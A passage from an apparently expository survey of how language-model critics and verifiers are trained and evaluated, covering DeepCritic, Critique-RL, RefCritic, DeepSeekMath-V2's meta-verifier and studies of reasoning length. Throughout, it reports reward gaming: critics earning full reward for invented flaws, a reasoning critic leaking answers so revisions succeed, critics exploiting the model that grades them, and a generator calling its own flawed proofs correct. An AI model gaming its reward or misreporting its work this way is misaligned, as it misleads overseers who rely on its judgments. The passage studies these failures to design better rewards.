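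After finetuning the small model on these critiques, the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO. One version used 40,700 human-labelled solutions, and another used 14,200 automatically labelled ones. To label a solution automatically, the researchers cut it off after each step and had a generator complete it many times. They marked a step as the first wrong one if no completion after it reached the right answer, but more than half of the completions from each earlier step did. They discarded solutions with no such step.

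The results are balanced F1 scores averaged over six test sets. A flawed solution counts as caught only if the critic identifies the right step.

| Critic | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 34.1% |
| After finetuning on 4,500 critiques | 54.1% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic labels | 63.5% |
| After reinforcement learning with human labels | 67.1% |
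| GPT-4o, untrained as a critic | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untrained as a critic | 63.4% |

The last row shows a reasoning model of the same size that was not specifically trained as a critic. It matched the version of DeepCritic trained with automatic labels, so much of what DeepCritic gained may be a general ability to reason at length. The version trained on human labels still beat the reasoning model by almost four points.

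DeepCritic's critiques also helped generators repair their solutions, although its reward didn't depend on repairs. On 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a generator of the same size rose from 74% to 77.2% when it revised the solutions that the critic had rejected. With the untrained model as critic, accuracy fell to 72.2%. DeepCritic's critiques also raised a 72-billion-parameter generator's accuracy from 77% to 82%.

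The reasoning model seemed to do even better as a critic in this test, bringing the smaller generator to 80%. But it often ignored the instruction to stop at the first error, worked through the rest of the problem and stated the correct answer in its critique, where the generator could copy it. Yang and colleagues therefore report this result separately. Any critic trained on repairs can take the same shortcut, because giving away the answer reliably makes a revision succeed.

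### Combining verdicts with repairs

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested what happens when a critic learns from repairs alone. They trained critics of school mathematics solutions with three different repair rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- The correctness of the revised answer minus the correctness of the original.
- 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a correct one and 0 if the final answer is wrong.

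Critics trained on either of the first two formulas became too cautious. The generator spoiled fewer correct answers but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. The two formulas have much the same effect because the correctness of the original answer does not depend on the critique, so subtracting it cannot favour one critique of that answer over another. The third formula gives little credit for leaving a correct answer alone. It produced an aggressive critic, which led the generator to fix more wrong answers but also spoil more correct ones. In all three cases, the repair reward mostly changed how readily the critic called an answer wrong, so the critic became better at judging either correct answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

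Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. The first uses only a verdict reward. The second adds the repair reward, keeps the verdict reward at a weight of 0.2, and penalises the critic for drifting from the model that the first stage produced. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Critic's training | Accuracy of verdicts | Generator's accuracy after revision |
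|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9% |
| Finetuning only | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Repair reward only, following CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Verdict reward only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The verdict reward produced much better verdicts than the repair reward, but the revised answers were about equally good. A verdict that an answer is wrong does not show the generator how to fix it. The comparison slightly favours the two-stage critic because it trained for up to twice as many steps as the critic with the verdict reward alone.

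Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, controlled for this difference. They trained a critic of mathematics solutions on verdicts for 600 steps, then continued for 300 more with or without a repair reward. The generator's accuracy on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 21.2% with the repair reward and 19.6% without it. Gains on two other test sets were similar, at 1.3 and 2.1 points. When the critic was built on a reasoning model, adding the repair stage raised accuracy by about one point on the 2025 AIME problems and left it almost unchanged or slightly lower on the other test sets.

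RefCritic calculates its repair reward differently from CTRL. The generator makes eight revisions for each critique, and the reward is the fraction that are correct, which is less noisy than a single pass or fail. The critic receives this reward only when the original answer was wrong and the critic said so. When the original answer was correct, the critic can get only the point for a correct verdict, and it gets no point if it calls the answer wrong.

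The repair reward also lowers the threshold for rejecting an answer. If half of the revisions to correctly rejected answers succeed, rejecting a flawed answer is worth 1.5 points on average, while accepting a sound one is worth 1. The critic then maximises its expected reward by rejecting any answer that is more than 40% likely to be flawed, compared with 50% under a reward for verdicts alone. This encourages more false alarms in doubtful cases, though better reasoning may leave the critic with fewer such cases.

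The critics' reasoning grew longer during RefCritic's training. Average output rose from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for the critic built on an ordinary model, and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the one built on a reasoning model. By comparison, CTRL's training capped each critique at 768 tokens. RefCritic also learned to locate errors without labels for individual steps. On ProcessBench, the critic built on the reasoning model averaged 77.1%, compared with 68.8% for the same model before training.

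All of these rewards need an answer that a program can check. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the repair reward to tasks such as dialogue and summarisation. The generator makes five revisions for each critique, and a judge model compares each revision with the original answer. The reward is the share of comparisons that the revisions win, counting a tie as half a win. For a critic built on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the win rate on new prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 71% to 81%. Training the same critic on a judge's preferences between critiques gave a win rate of only 72%.

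The drawback is that the critic now learns from a judge's preferences. If the original answer is already good, a critique that leaves it alone can expect a tie and half a point, but a nitpick that leads to cosmetic changes the judge prefers can earn a full point.

Critics from 2026 are trained with the same methods. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for sarcasm detection and rewards feedback only when the revision is verifiably better. Feedback that changes nothing gets a neutral reward, which is meant to discourage generic comments.

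| Work | Verdict reward | Repair reward |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, CTRL | none | 1 if the revised program passes all tests |
| Yang and colleagues, DeepCritic | 1 for naming the first wrong step, or for recognising that there is none | none |
| Xi and colleagues, Critique-RL | 1 for a correct verdict, with a lower weight in the second stage | 1 if the revised answer is correct, in the second stage only |
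| Tang and colleagues, RefCritic | 1 for a correct verdict | share of eight revisions that are correct, for rightly rejected answers only |
| Yu and colleagues | none | share of comparisons with the original that the revisions win |
| *ProCrit* | higher scores for correct answers and lower scores for wrong ones | credit for verifiable improvement |
| *SWE-Critix* | +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one | none |

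### Training the generator to keep correct answers

False complaints do less damage if the generator can resist them. In the two-state example, halving the chance that a false complaint turns a right answer wrong would raise the limit from 75% to 86% without any change to the critic. *ReCrit* trains the generator to resist false complaints. The model answers a multiple-choice science question, receives feedback and answers again. The feedback comes from templates that challenge the answer, ask for a check or express approval. It contains no information about the question, so its tone doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

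| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 |

Compared with leaving the answer unchanged, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowers the reward by 1.6 points, and correcting a wrong answer raises it by 1.1. If the reward depended only on the final answer, the loss and the gain would be equal. When the researchers tried such a reward on a 9-billion-parameter model, corrections rose from 2.8% to 3.9% of questions, but correct answers given up also rose, from 2.7% to 3.7%, so the net benefit of the second attempt stayed close to zero.

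With the full method, average accuracy after feedback rose from 45% to 56% for this model and from 38% to 51% for a smaller one. But both models changed more correct answers to wrong ones on all three test sets. On chemistry questions, for example, the smaller model's changes from wrong to correct rose from 1% to 16.5%, and its changes from correct to wrong rose from 1.5% to 6%.

The reward itself does not seem to be why the trained model gives up more correct answers. Before the researchers added a separate model to read the candidate answers and choose one, the 9-billion-parameter model gave up 1.7% of correct answers, less than the untrained model's 2.7%. Adding the separate model raised that share to 4.6%, but it also increased corrections from 8.1% to 13.5%. The experiments do not show how well the training would protect against a real critic, which can support a false complaint with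 a specific and plausible argument.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A critic can earn either reward with untrue complaints. Tang and colleagues noticed this problem before they began reinforcement learning. Finetuning had raised the accuracy of one critic's verdicts on AIME solutions from 52% to 81%, but the generator's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15%. When the researchers read the critiques, they found that many correct verdicts rested on flawed or superficial reasoning. The 81% may also be less impressive than it looks, because the generator solved only 14% of these problems. Unless the test set was balanced, a critic that rejected every solution would have scored about 86%.

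Asking a critic to locate the error makes guessing harder, but it does not guarantee a sound reason. The DeepCritic paper illustrates its method with a problem about four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. The solution calls the smallest integer *x*, writes the sum as 4*x* + 12 = *y*², and claims in its second step that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The trained critic rejects this step as too strong, arguing that *y* only has to be even.

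But the claim is true. Since *x* is even, 4*x* is a multiple of 8, and *y*² must leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 8. That is only possible if *y* is 2 more than a multiple of 4, so *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 are both divisible by 4. The smallest solution is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, where *y* is 6 and the two numbers are 4 and 8. The critic could fairly have objected that the solution skips this argument, but it did not account for *x* being even and called a true statement false. The paper treats the second step as the error, so this critique would still earn the full reward.

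Repairs can hide false complaints too. One of CTRL's sample critiques concerns a program that counts the substrings of a binary string containing at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The program counts the two groups separately and adds the totals, so it double-counts any substring in both groups. For the string "0" with *k* = 1, it returns 2 instead of 1. The critic correctly rejects the program and mentions the overlap, but it also falsely claims that the program misses some substrings and recommends checking them all with nested loops. A revision that follows this advice would be slow but correct, and on short strings it would pass the tests, so the false claim would earn the same reward as the true one.

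*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a paper on critics of generated images, makes the same objection to a simple verdict reward, that a critic can score well by guessing or by following superficial patterns. Its critic marks errors with boxes on the image, which a rule can check more easily than a written explanation. Critiques of proofs and programs rarely allow such a simple check, so a person or model has to read them and decide whether the flaws they name exist. This is called meta-verification.

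## Rewarding a critic only for flaws that exist

When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to write mathematical proofs, it had to deal with false reports of flaws. A proof has no final answer to compare with a known result, so the model had to learn from the judgment of a separate verifier. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains why the company first trained this verifier on scores alone and then added another model to check its critiques.

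### How an invented flaw earns full reward

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, summarises any issues it finds and gives the proof a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap gets 0. To create training data, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write and repeatedly refine proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning with the reward

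R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the response contains a critique and a score in the required format, and 0 otherwise.

A short proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n might use only the factorization (n − 1)n(n + 1) and the fact that at least one of these factors is even. It would leave out the fact that one of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3. The expert might consider this an omitted detail and give the proof 0.5.

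A verifier that points out the missing factor of 3 and gives a score of 0.5 earns the full reward of 1. But a verifier that gives 0.5 because it wrongly marks the factorisation as an error also earns 1, so the reward reinforces a hallucinated flaw. A verifier that finds the real omission but gives too harsh a score of 0 earns only 0.5.

The loophole mainly affects flawed proofs. On a sound proof, a false complaint usually comes with a lower score, which reduces the reward.

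### Grading the critique as well as the score

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade critiques written by the first verifier. A critique gets 0 if all the defects it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if every defect is real or it reports none, but this drops to 0.5 if it describes something inaccurately or gives a score that does not fit the defects it found.

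The researchers then trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades, with the same kind of reward they had used for the verifier. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the critique, explains what is wrong with the critique and grades it. Its grade becomes a third factor in the verifier's reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The table applies both rewards to the divisibility proof, assuming that the meta-verifier grades correctly.

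| Critique | Score given | Old reward | Meta-verifier's grade | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing factor of 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says the factorisation is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes both complaints | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names the missing factor of 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The invented flaw now earns nothing, and adding it to a true complaint halves the reward. Reporting no flaws earns the same as reporting both, so for minor flaws the new reward favours a critic that leaves out doubtful complaints. If a proof has a fatal error, a critic that scores it 1 earns nothing because that score is as wrong as possible.

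When the rewards are multiplied, a critic whose score reward is zero gets no credit for its explanation, however good. *OmniVerifier-M1* compares multiplied and separate rewards for critics of generated images. The separate version trained the verdict on every image, then used a second copy of each flawed image to train only the location of the error. Separating the rewards raised one model's score on a visual verification test from 66.1% to 66.8% and another's from 67.1% to 68.0%. These gains are small, and the problem should be milder in DeepSeek's system, where a score that is off by half a point still earns partial credit.

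On held-out proofs, the average grade of the DeepSeek verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. Since a grade can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, between 15% and 30% of the critiques must have had a fault at first, and between 4% and 8% afterwards. The verifier could have raised its average by reporting fewer defects, because a critique that reports none normally gets full marks. But its scores would have become less accurate if it had started to overlook many flaws.

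A bigger concern is that the meta-verifier measured the improvement, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from this same model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from false complaints that the meta-verifier misses. *OmniVerifier-M1* warns that critics can exploit a model whose grades are used to reward them. New expert grades would better test whether the verifier invents fewer flaws.

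The same idea can make a generator more honest about its own work. Shao and colleagues found that when their generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 in the generator's reward and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. The self-assessment portion rewards an accurate score and valid criticisms. A generator whose proof deserves 0 can still earn 0.24 by correctly explaining the fatal error, but it earns nothing if it calls the proof complete.

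### Labelling proofs without experts

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples that experts take longer to label. Shao and colleagues first sped up this work by giving the experts several model-written critiques of each proof. The experts then mostly had to check the reported flaws, which is exactly what a meta-verifier does, so the researchers automated the process:

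1. The verifier writes *n* independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a flaw *m* times. The critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm its findings.
3. If at least *k* of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets a label of 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

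Many critiques can produce a reliable label even if each one usually misses the flaw. Suppose a proof has one fatal error, each critique has an independent 20% chance of finding it, and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes. The table shows what happens if two valid critiques are enough for a label (*k* = 2).

| Critiques that find the error | Result | With 8 critiques | With 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
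| Two or more | labelled as flawed | 50% | 99.3% |
| Exactly one | discarded or sent to an expert | 34% | 0.6% |
| None | wrongly labelled as sound | 17% | 0.1% |

The procedure relies on the meta-verifier to filter out invented flaws, which would otherwise accumulate along with real ones with more critiques. This is plausible because a critic has to examine every step and find anything the proof leaves out, whereas a meta-verifier starts with a specific claim about a specific step. If the claim is that (n − 1)n(n + 1) does not equal n³ − n, the meta-verifier can multiply out the product without solving the problem or judging the whole proof. Shao and colleagues also report that language models need fewer examples to learn this task than to learn to find flaws.

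Some complaints are harder to check. DeepCritic's false objection to a claim about divisibility by 4 sounds reasonable until one works out the missing argument. To check a complaint that a step lacks justification, the meta-verifier may have to prove the step.

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no agreement rate. Mathematicians graded the finished model's proofs. With a search that checked each candidate proof 64 times, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates. That score reflects the generator, the search and the verifier together, so it does not show how much meta-verification contributed.

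### Comparing critiques with expert notes

DeepSeek's meta-verifier assesses whether a flaw exists without a reference to check against. Kong and colleagues instead collected about 2,000 training proofs with expert notes on where each proof goes wrong and why. The judge from their benchmark scores each critique against these notes, using the same rule as before. They used this score as the reward to train a critic with GRPO, starting from Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters.

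The drawback is that an expert must annotate each proof. The reward also closes the loophole only partly, because a critic that rejects a flawed proof for a completely wrong reason still gets half a point. Even so, it discourages unfounded rejections. If a critic suspects a flaw but cannot identify it, rejecting the proof earns at most half a point, while accepting it earns a full point if the proof is sound. Rejecting therefore has the higher expected reward only if the probability of a flaw is above two-thirds, compared with one-half when the reward depends on the verdict alone.

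Kong and colleagues tested successive versions of the critic on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training.

| Critic | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 51.6% | 23.9% | 61.5% |
| Trained with a verdict reward | 67.3% | 34.5% | 66.4% |
| Trained with a reward for matching expert notes | 72.1% | 33.9% | 69.0% |
| With additional difficult proofs | 79.8% | 43.2% | 66.4% |
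| With additional correct proofs as well | 77.0% | 18.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting), for comparison | 80.0% | 36.8% | 70.6% |

Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict raised recall by 4.8 points without increasing false alarms. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if all 94 proofs were flawed, 4.8 points would be fewer than five proofs. The test also scored only the verdicts, so it does not show directly whether the trained critic gave better reasons.

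The choice of training proofs made a larger difference. The researchers had selected difficult proofs for the experts to annotate, and most of these were flawed. Training on more of them made the critic too ready to reject proofs. To balance the data, they had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, then kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models accepted. Adding these cut the false-alarm rate from 43.2% to 18.6%, while recall fell by less than three points. A critic can therefore raise false alarms because it has seen too few sound answers in training, and a better reward for its reasons does not fix this.

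### Learning from human critiques

Tasks such as creative writing have no numbered steps for an expert to mark as wrong. In *ENGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train critics to compare two answers to the same prompt, write a critique and choose the better one. A guess is right half the time, so rewarding only the correct choice reinforces many bad critiques. Human critiques would help, but only 12,000 of the 60,000 training comparisons include one. The other 48,000 have only a label for the preferred answer.

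The method, called EnGRICH, uses a second model, MetaCritic, during training. MetaCritic lists the points that a good critique of the two answers should make, having learned from lists that a larger model extracted from human critiques. It then checks whether the critic's text makes each point correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong. If *m* points match, *u* are missing and *e* are incorrect, the quality of the critique is

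q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critic scores higher by omitting a point than by getting it wrong. For example, a critique that gets three points right, misses one and misstates another scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had left out the misstated point, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75.

A critique earns 1 + λq if it chooses the correct answer, where q is the critique's quality and λ sets how much it counts. It earns 0 if it chooses the wrong answer and −1 if its format is invalid. A well-argued critique that chooses the wrong answer therefore never earns more than a poor critique that chooses the right one.

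To make MetaCritic useful for comparisons without a human critique, the researchers keep training it alongside the critic. MetaCritic gets more reward when its list gives higher scores to critiques with the correct choice than to those with the wrong choice. For comparisons with a human critique, its list should also rank the critiques in the same order as the list derived from the human critique.

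EnGRICH also handles the case where every sampled critique chooses the wrong answer, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. The critic receives MetaCritic's notes on one of the failed critiques, but not which answer is correct, and generates another critique. If the new critique chooses the correct answer, it replaces the failed one.

Across seven benchmarks, a critic built on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged 70.3% accuracy when trained with EnGRICH, compared with 67.4% when trained only on correct choices. A smaller critic built on Qwen3-4B averaged 69.2% with EnGRICH and 65.9% without it.

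Li and colleagues also measured how often a correct choice came with a bad reason. GPT-5.5 compared the critiques behind correct choices with human critiques, and classified a critique as unreliable if its agreement with the human's core arguments was 0.5 or lower. For the Gemma critic, 17% were unreliable. When only *q* was removed from the reward, 26% were unreliable and average accuracy was about two points lower. Unlike the DeepSeek result, this measurement came from a model that had not supplied the training reward.

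However, *q* covers only the points on MetaCritic's list, so a critic can invent a complaint about something else without lowering its score. EnGRICH encourages critiques that make the same arguments as people, but it does not directly penalise every hallucinated flaw, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier is meant to do.

### Flaws that the critic and its checker both miss

DeepSeek's meta-verifier can make critiques more precise, but it does not find flaws that the critic missed. Its instructions tell it to accept a critique that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Only the score reward penalises such a miss, and that reward does not require a complete list of flaws. If a proof has three fatal errors, a critic that correctly describes one of them and gives a score of 0 earns full reward. A generator that follows this critique may fix one error and leave the other two.

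A meta-verifier could also look for missed errors. *ScalePRM* (2025), a paper on training models that judge each step of a solution, includes a prompt for reviewing every step of an earlier verification to find both missed errors and correct steps marked as wrong. But the meta-verifier then has to search for flaws itself, which removes much of the advantage of checking a specific claim.

The critic and the meta-verifier can also make the same mistakes. In DeepSeek's final system, a single model does both jobs. If it misunderstands a theorem, it may raise a false complaint as the critic and then confirm it as the meta-verifier.

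Automatic labelling can make these blind spots worse. The earlier calculation assumed that each critique had a 20% chance of finding the error, but that chance is zero for a kind of error the model never recognises. All 32 critiques will miss it, and the proof will enter the training data with a label of 1. In the next round, the verifier will get full reward for missing the error and none for finding it and giving the proof 0.

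The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad provided a test of whether models share blind spots. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote and checked proofs for the competition, built on NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. During its search, the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments, which were split between two versions of the model. One version had trained on about 415,000 examples, including 52,000 of meta-verification.

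Official graders gave the system's proofs 30 out of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The system's own verifier had estimated about 32, as did a separate jury of models that graded the proofs after the contest. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the models gave about four points in total and the official graders gave two. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models probably shared a blind spot, since random errors by one verifier would not explain why the jury made the same mistake. A difference of about two points on two problems is small, but it shows that agreement between separate models does not guarantee that a human expert would agree.

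## Giving one critic longer to think

A developer can change how long a critic thinks without retraining it, and can choose a different length for each answer. Longer thinking should help a critic that misses flaws because it stops too early, but one that misinterprets a theorem may only produce a longer argument for the same mistake.

### What a critic does with the extra time

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) prompted reasoning models to judge solutions in mathematics and programming. On one programming problem, the judge worked out what a step of the solution did, looked for edge cases, went back to the problem's conditions and then rechecked its own assessment.

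A long chain of thought does not always contain such checks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether judges did any work of their own, such as tracing the code or rederiving a rule from examples. Some of its tests use ARC, a set of puzzles in which a rule turns one grid into another. In 89–100% of the cases where a judge approved a wrong answer, it had accepted the proposed rule and repeated the worked examples without testing the rule on the new grid. Reviewers also considered 30–75% of a weak judge's correct rejections lucky, because the judge had not done the work to justify them.

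According to the same analysis, critics miss flaws because they do too little work and invent objections because they do the wrong kind of work. Extra thinking should therefore improve recall more reliably than precision, since a critic can use it to make checks it would have skipped, but also to pursue an irrelevant concern.

### How developers control the length

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, usually low, medium or high. It influences how much the model writes but doesn't set an exact amount, so a critic on high effort can still check an easy answer quickly. A token budget is stricter, because it cuts off the chain of thought at a set length and makes the critic give its verdict. Developers can also use a technique called budget forcing, which makes a model continue by adding the word "Wait" each time it would otherwise stop thinking.

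Splitting up the job also gets a critic to reason more. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, the critic writes a separate chain of thought for each step of a solution instead of one for the whole solution. The solutions in ProcessBench average 7.6 steps, so this takes roughly as much compute as judging each solution eight times.

| Critic | ProcessBench score, one chain of thought | One chain per step |
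|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 78.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 79.3 |

The larger DeepSeek model improved from 67.7 to 75.0 on the hardest problems but fell from 83.9 to 80.3 on school mathematics. False alarms may explain the drop, since every separate check adds another chance of one. If each check wrongly rejects a sound step 2% of the time, the critic will reject about 15% of sound eight-step solutions.

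The researchers also found that an answer is more likely to be correct if it passes a critic that checks every step than if it passes one that judges the whole answer at once. But the step-by-step critic rejects more correct answers.

### Judges that think and judges that do not

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) directly tests the effect of thinking before judging by comparing two kinds of judge trained from the same base models and data. Both read a question with two answers and choose the better one. The reasoning judge writes a chain of thought first, and reinforcement learning gives it +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. The other, DirectJudge, learns to choose immediately. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of such comparisons.

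| Category | DirectJudge, 7B | Reasoning judge, 7B | DirectJudge, 32B | Reasoning judge, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Thinking improved accuracy by 10.5 and 7.4 points in the reasoning category, which includes code and mathematics. In the other three categories, it helped in three of the six comparisons and hurt in the rest. When the researchers capped the chain of thought at different lengths, higher caps gave better overall accuracy at all three model sizes tested.

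Training also made the 32B judge more likely to use words that signal self-checking, which appeared in 63% of its responses, compared with 53% for the untrained model. In one example, the untrained model summarised two programs and picked one, while the trained judge tried out examples and returned to the instructions several times. These counts measure how often the judge wrote as if it were checking, but not whether the checks were sound.

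*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also found that models judge more accurately with thinking switched on. But choosing between two answers doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, because a judge can invent a flaw in both and still pick the better one.

### Longer reasoning about hard proofs

*Hard2Verify* tests critics on single solutions, where they can miss flaws or raise false alarms. The researchers collected 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Annotators, most with advanced degrees, spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked 780 steps as wrong, counting any step that was false, lacked justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

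Weak critics approved nearly every step. Even a relatively strong open model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one value.

Higher effort helped all three models tested at several effort settings. From low to high effort, balanced F1 on individual steps rose from 59.7% to 70.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 61.5% to 74.6% for gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5 improved from about 76% to 86%, a relative gain of 12.3%. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort runs of gpt-oss-20b brought almost no gain.

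These scores do not separate recall from false alarms, but the benchmark's other results allow an estimate. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b has a balanced accuracy of 78.1% and a balanced F1 of 74.6%. Only one pair of rates, about 94% and 62%, has that average and harmonic mean. Critics on this benchmark tend to approve too much, so the lower rate is almost certainly recall. If so, the model caught about 62% of wrong steps and rejected about 6% of sound ones.

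If the false-alarm rate was also 6% at low effort, recall at low effort was only about 45%. Even if the model raised no false alarms at low effort, extra thinking raised the false-alarm rate by at most six points, while recall rose by about 17 points. If the model raised more false alarms at low effort than at high effort, extra thinking improved both measures.

### OpenAI's budget sweep

Trębacz and colleagues found a different pattern in code review at OpenAI. They started with human-verified comments from an earlier review model, including some on serious bugs that the code's authors had confirmed. They gave GPT-5.1-Codex different inference budgets for reviewing the same code and measured how many of the known bugs it found.

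The critic could find a large share of the serious bugs using only a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used to write the code. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code written by Codex itself, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. Shared blind spots may contribute, since the same underlying model wrote and reviewed that code, but the test does not isolate their effect. A team whose code comes mostly from models is likely to lose more recall by cutting the budget.

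As the authors point out, the test cannot show whether new findings are correct. It may also make small budgets look better than they are, because it consists of bugs that an earlier model found. This could explain why extra thinking improved recall less here than on *Hard2Verify*, where experts looked for every error. The post plots recall at each budget but gives no figures for false alarms, so the size of that improvement is unknown.

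### Errors planted in a model's own reasoning

Thinking longer helps only if the model notices a mistake when it looks again. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* tests whether models do this by inserting an error into their chain of thought and letting them continue. GPT-5 wrote the inserted text, a short piece of reasoning with an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6. The tests used Qwen3-4B and three models based on DeepSeek-R1, on school mathematics and harder competition problems.

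Qwen3-4B corrected the error within its chain of thought on 43% of the school problems and 82% of the competition problems. The DeepSeek models did so on fewer than 6% of the school problems. On 55–78% of them, the chain of thought ended with a wrong result but the final answer was correct, which the researchers call hidden self-correction. They found the same pattern on new problems, which the models could not have memorised, and when they hid the question so that a model could not solve it again.

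A correction that never appears in the text is of little use in a critique, because the reader does not learn what was wrong. Such corrections are also rare outside this experiment. When no error was planted, a wrong chain of thought led to a correct answer in fewer than 2% of cases. A planted arithmetic error is probably easier to notice than a mistake the model makes itself.

Budget forcing improved recovery from planted errors for every model and dataset. But a model can also repeat the mistake when it checks again. When asked to find the error in a calculation that included 7 + 2 + 20 = 30, the largest DeepSeek model said it would double-check, added 9 and 20, got 30 again and approved the step.

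The researchers then looked for what separates successful recovery from ordinary reasoning inside the model. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations from runs that recovered from a planted error, and subtracted the average from ordinary runs on the same questions. They call the difference *v* the critique vector. They then added a multiple of it to the activations *h* at one layer while the model was running:

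h′ = h + αv

A positive α makes recovery more likely, and a negative α makes it less likely. On school problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 77% without the vector, nearly 90% with α = 1 and just above 50% with α = −1. With a positive α, the DeepSeek model also found that 9 + 20 is 29. The vector improved accuracy at every number of forced continuations, so the gain did not come from length alone.

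The vector also helped models find errors in other solutions. With α = 1, all four models detected about 5% more of the errors in ProcessBench, but Qwen3-4B also rejected slightly more correct solutions. The researchers suspect that constantly pushing a model towards doubt can make it misread sound reasoning. The F1 score still rose, so the vector did more than make the models object more often.

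### When extra reasoning does harm

Forcing a model to keep thinking eventually lowers its accuracy. In one test in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain of thought grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. The model was solving problems, but a critic that works through a solution again does much the same thing, so it may face the same risk.

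*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that reasoning helps judges when they have to verify steps and makes little difference when the better answer is obvious. But it sometimes leads them to consider irrelevant points and reach a worse verdict. In a written critique, such points would appear as nitpicks or unfounded complaints.

Small judges can also do worse with more tokens. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens with reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens. The short verdicts were more accurate on mathematics for 8 of 13 models, while reasoning was better on general tasks for 8 of 13. On a test of what pronouns refer to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

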